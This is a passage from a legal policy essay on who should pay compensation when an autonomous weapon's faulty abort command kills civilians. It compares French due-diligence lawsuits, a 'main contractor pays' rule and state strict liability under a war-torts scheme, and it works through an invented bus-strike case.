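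French due diligence law offers another route. La Lettre's *Après TotalEnergies, MBDA poursuivi en justice pour manquement à son devoir* (2026) reported on 23 November that the law firm Cogeres and an association, Actionnaires pour le climat, had sued the missile maker MBDA for breaching its duty of vigilance. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إحالة مجموعة «إم بي دي إيه» إلى القضاء الفرنسي* (2026), MBDA is accused of supplying parts that the Israeli army used to bomb Gaza. Ayad reports a similar action against Thales over its partnership with the Israeli company Elbit Systems to make combat drones. These actions concern customers and partners, and no court has yet decided whether the same duty would cover a manager who ignores a faulty abort command.

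### Making the main contractor pay

Saxon's proposed "Major Contractor pays" rule would be simpler. The main contractor would pay for damage from autonomous weapons, then recover the money from the suppliers responsible. No court could apply the rule without new legislation.

Saxon's rule would spare victims from working out which component failed. In the invented case, the fault might lie in the tracker, the radio or the software connecting them, and only the main contractor can easily find out. The Shuheibar family could name a component maker only because a marked part survived the explosion. Under the rule, a family would need to identify the weapon's main contractor, which may still be difficult if little debris remains.

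Companies would object to the cost. If the manufacturer sold 1,000 munitions at €60,000 each and owed €500,000 for each of the nine deaths, the total of €4.5 million would be 7.5 per cent of the contract's value, or €4,500 per munition. Insurance would spread this cost, and the manufacturer would probably add it to the price. If a small software supplier caused the fault but could pay only €1 million, the main contractor would have to pay the other €3.5 million. The contractor would therefore have a reason to check the supplier's finances and test its software, but also a reason to avoid small suppliers.

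The harm costs the same whether or not the price includes it, and at present the victims bear most of that cost, so a higher price is not a good reason to reject the rule. The objection is stronger if liability makes insurance unavailable, since a state at war may then have to promise to cover the manufacturer's losses to keep production going. American law already allows the government to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. If the government paid every claim, the manufacturer would have little financial reason to correct the fault.

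Secrecy matters less under Saxon's rule than in a negligence trial, because the main contractor and its suppliers could settle the technical dispute in confidential arbitration after the victims receive their money. But someone still has to confirm that this munition hit the bus, and the army may refuse to release the log.

The hardest objection is that the manufacturer does not control how the weapon is used. If a commander receives a clear warning that the abort command is unreliable and still attacks beside a busy road, making the manufacturer pay would be unfair and would remove some of the state's incentive to act carefully. The rule would work better if it covered only failures of functions that the manufacturer supplied, and let the manufacturer recover money from a state that ignored warnings or changed the software. Responsibility is easier to divide this way for a semi-autonomous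 weapon, because a person chose the target and there may be a record of that choice.

### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Nobody could then be punished under criminal law. Crootof would therefore make the state pay first, by holding it strictly liable for serious violations of IHL by these weapons. Victims could claim compensation for a tort, or civil wrong, without having to prove fault.

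That version would not clearly help the families of the bus passengers killed in the attack by a semi-autonomous weapon, because the state may not have violated IHL. Bo and colleagues also find it difficult to establish when unintended harm amounts to a breach for which a state is responsible. In 2022 Crootof proposed a broader system in which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The families could claim under it even if the operator, the commander and the army had all followed the rules.

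States have accepted liability without fault before, though not for attacks in war. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not the state was careless. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris there. But such accidents are rare. At €500,000 per death, a state would owe €5 billion for a war that killed 10,000 civilians, and few governments would agree in advance to pay that to people on the enemy's side. A treaty limited to failures of weapon functions would cost much less and might be easier to negotiate, though it would exclude most civilian victims of war.

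Crootof's proposal handles secrecy better than a negligence claim does. The state would have to admit that its munition hit the bus, but it would not have to explain why it attacked the tank or how the software works. A government could still block the claim by denying the strike, so the system would need an independent body with access to the logs.

It also makes the party that controls where and when the weapon is used pay first. But on its own, it would let the manufacturer avoid paying for a fault that it hid. A contract could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to reimburse the state for compensation paid because of an undisclosed fault. The state would pay the families €4.5 million and claim it from the manufacturer because the manager had concealed the six failures. The manufacturer could then seek the money from its software supplier. If the manager had disclosed the failures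 and the army had accepted the risk, the state would bear the cost itself.
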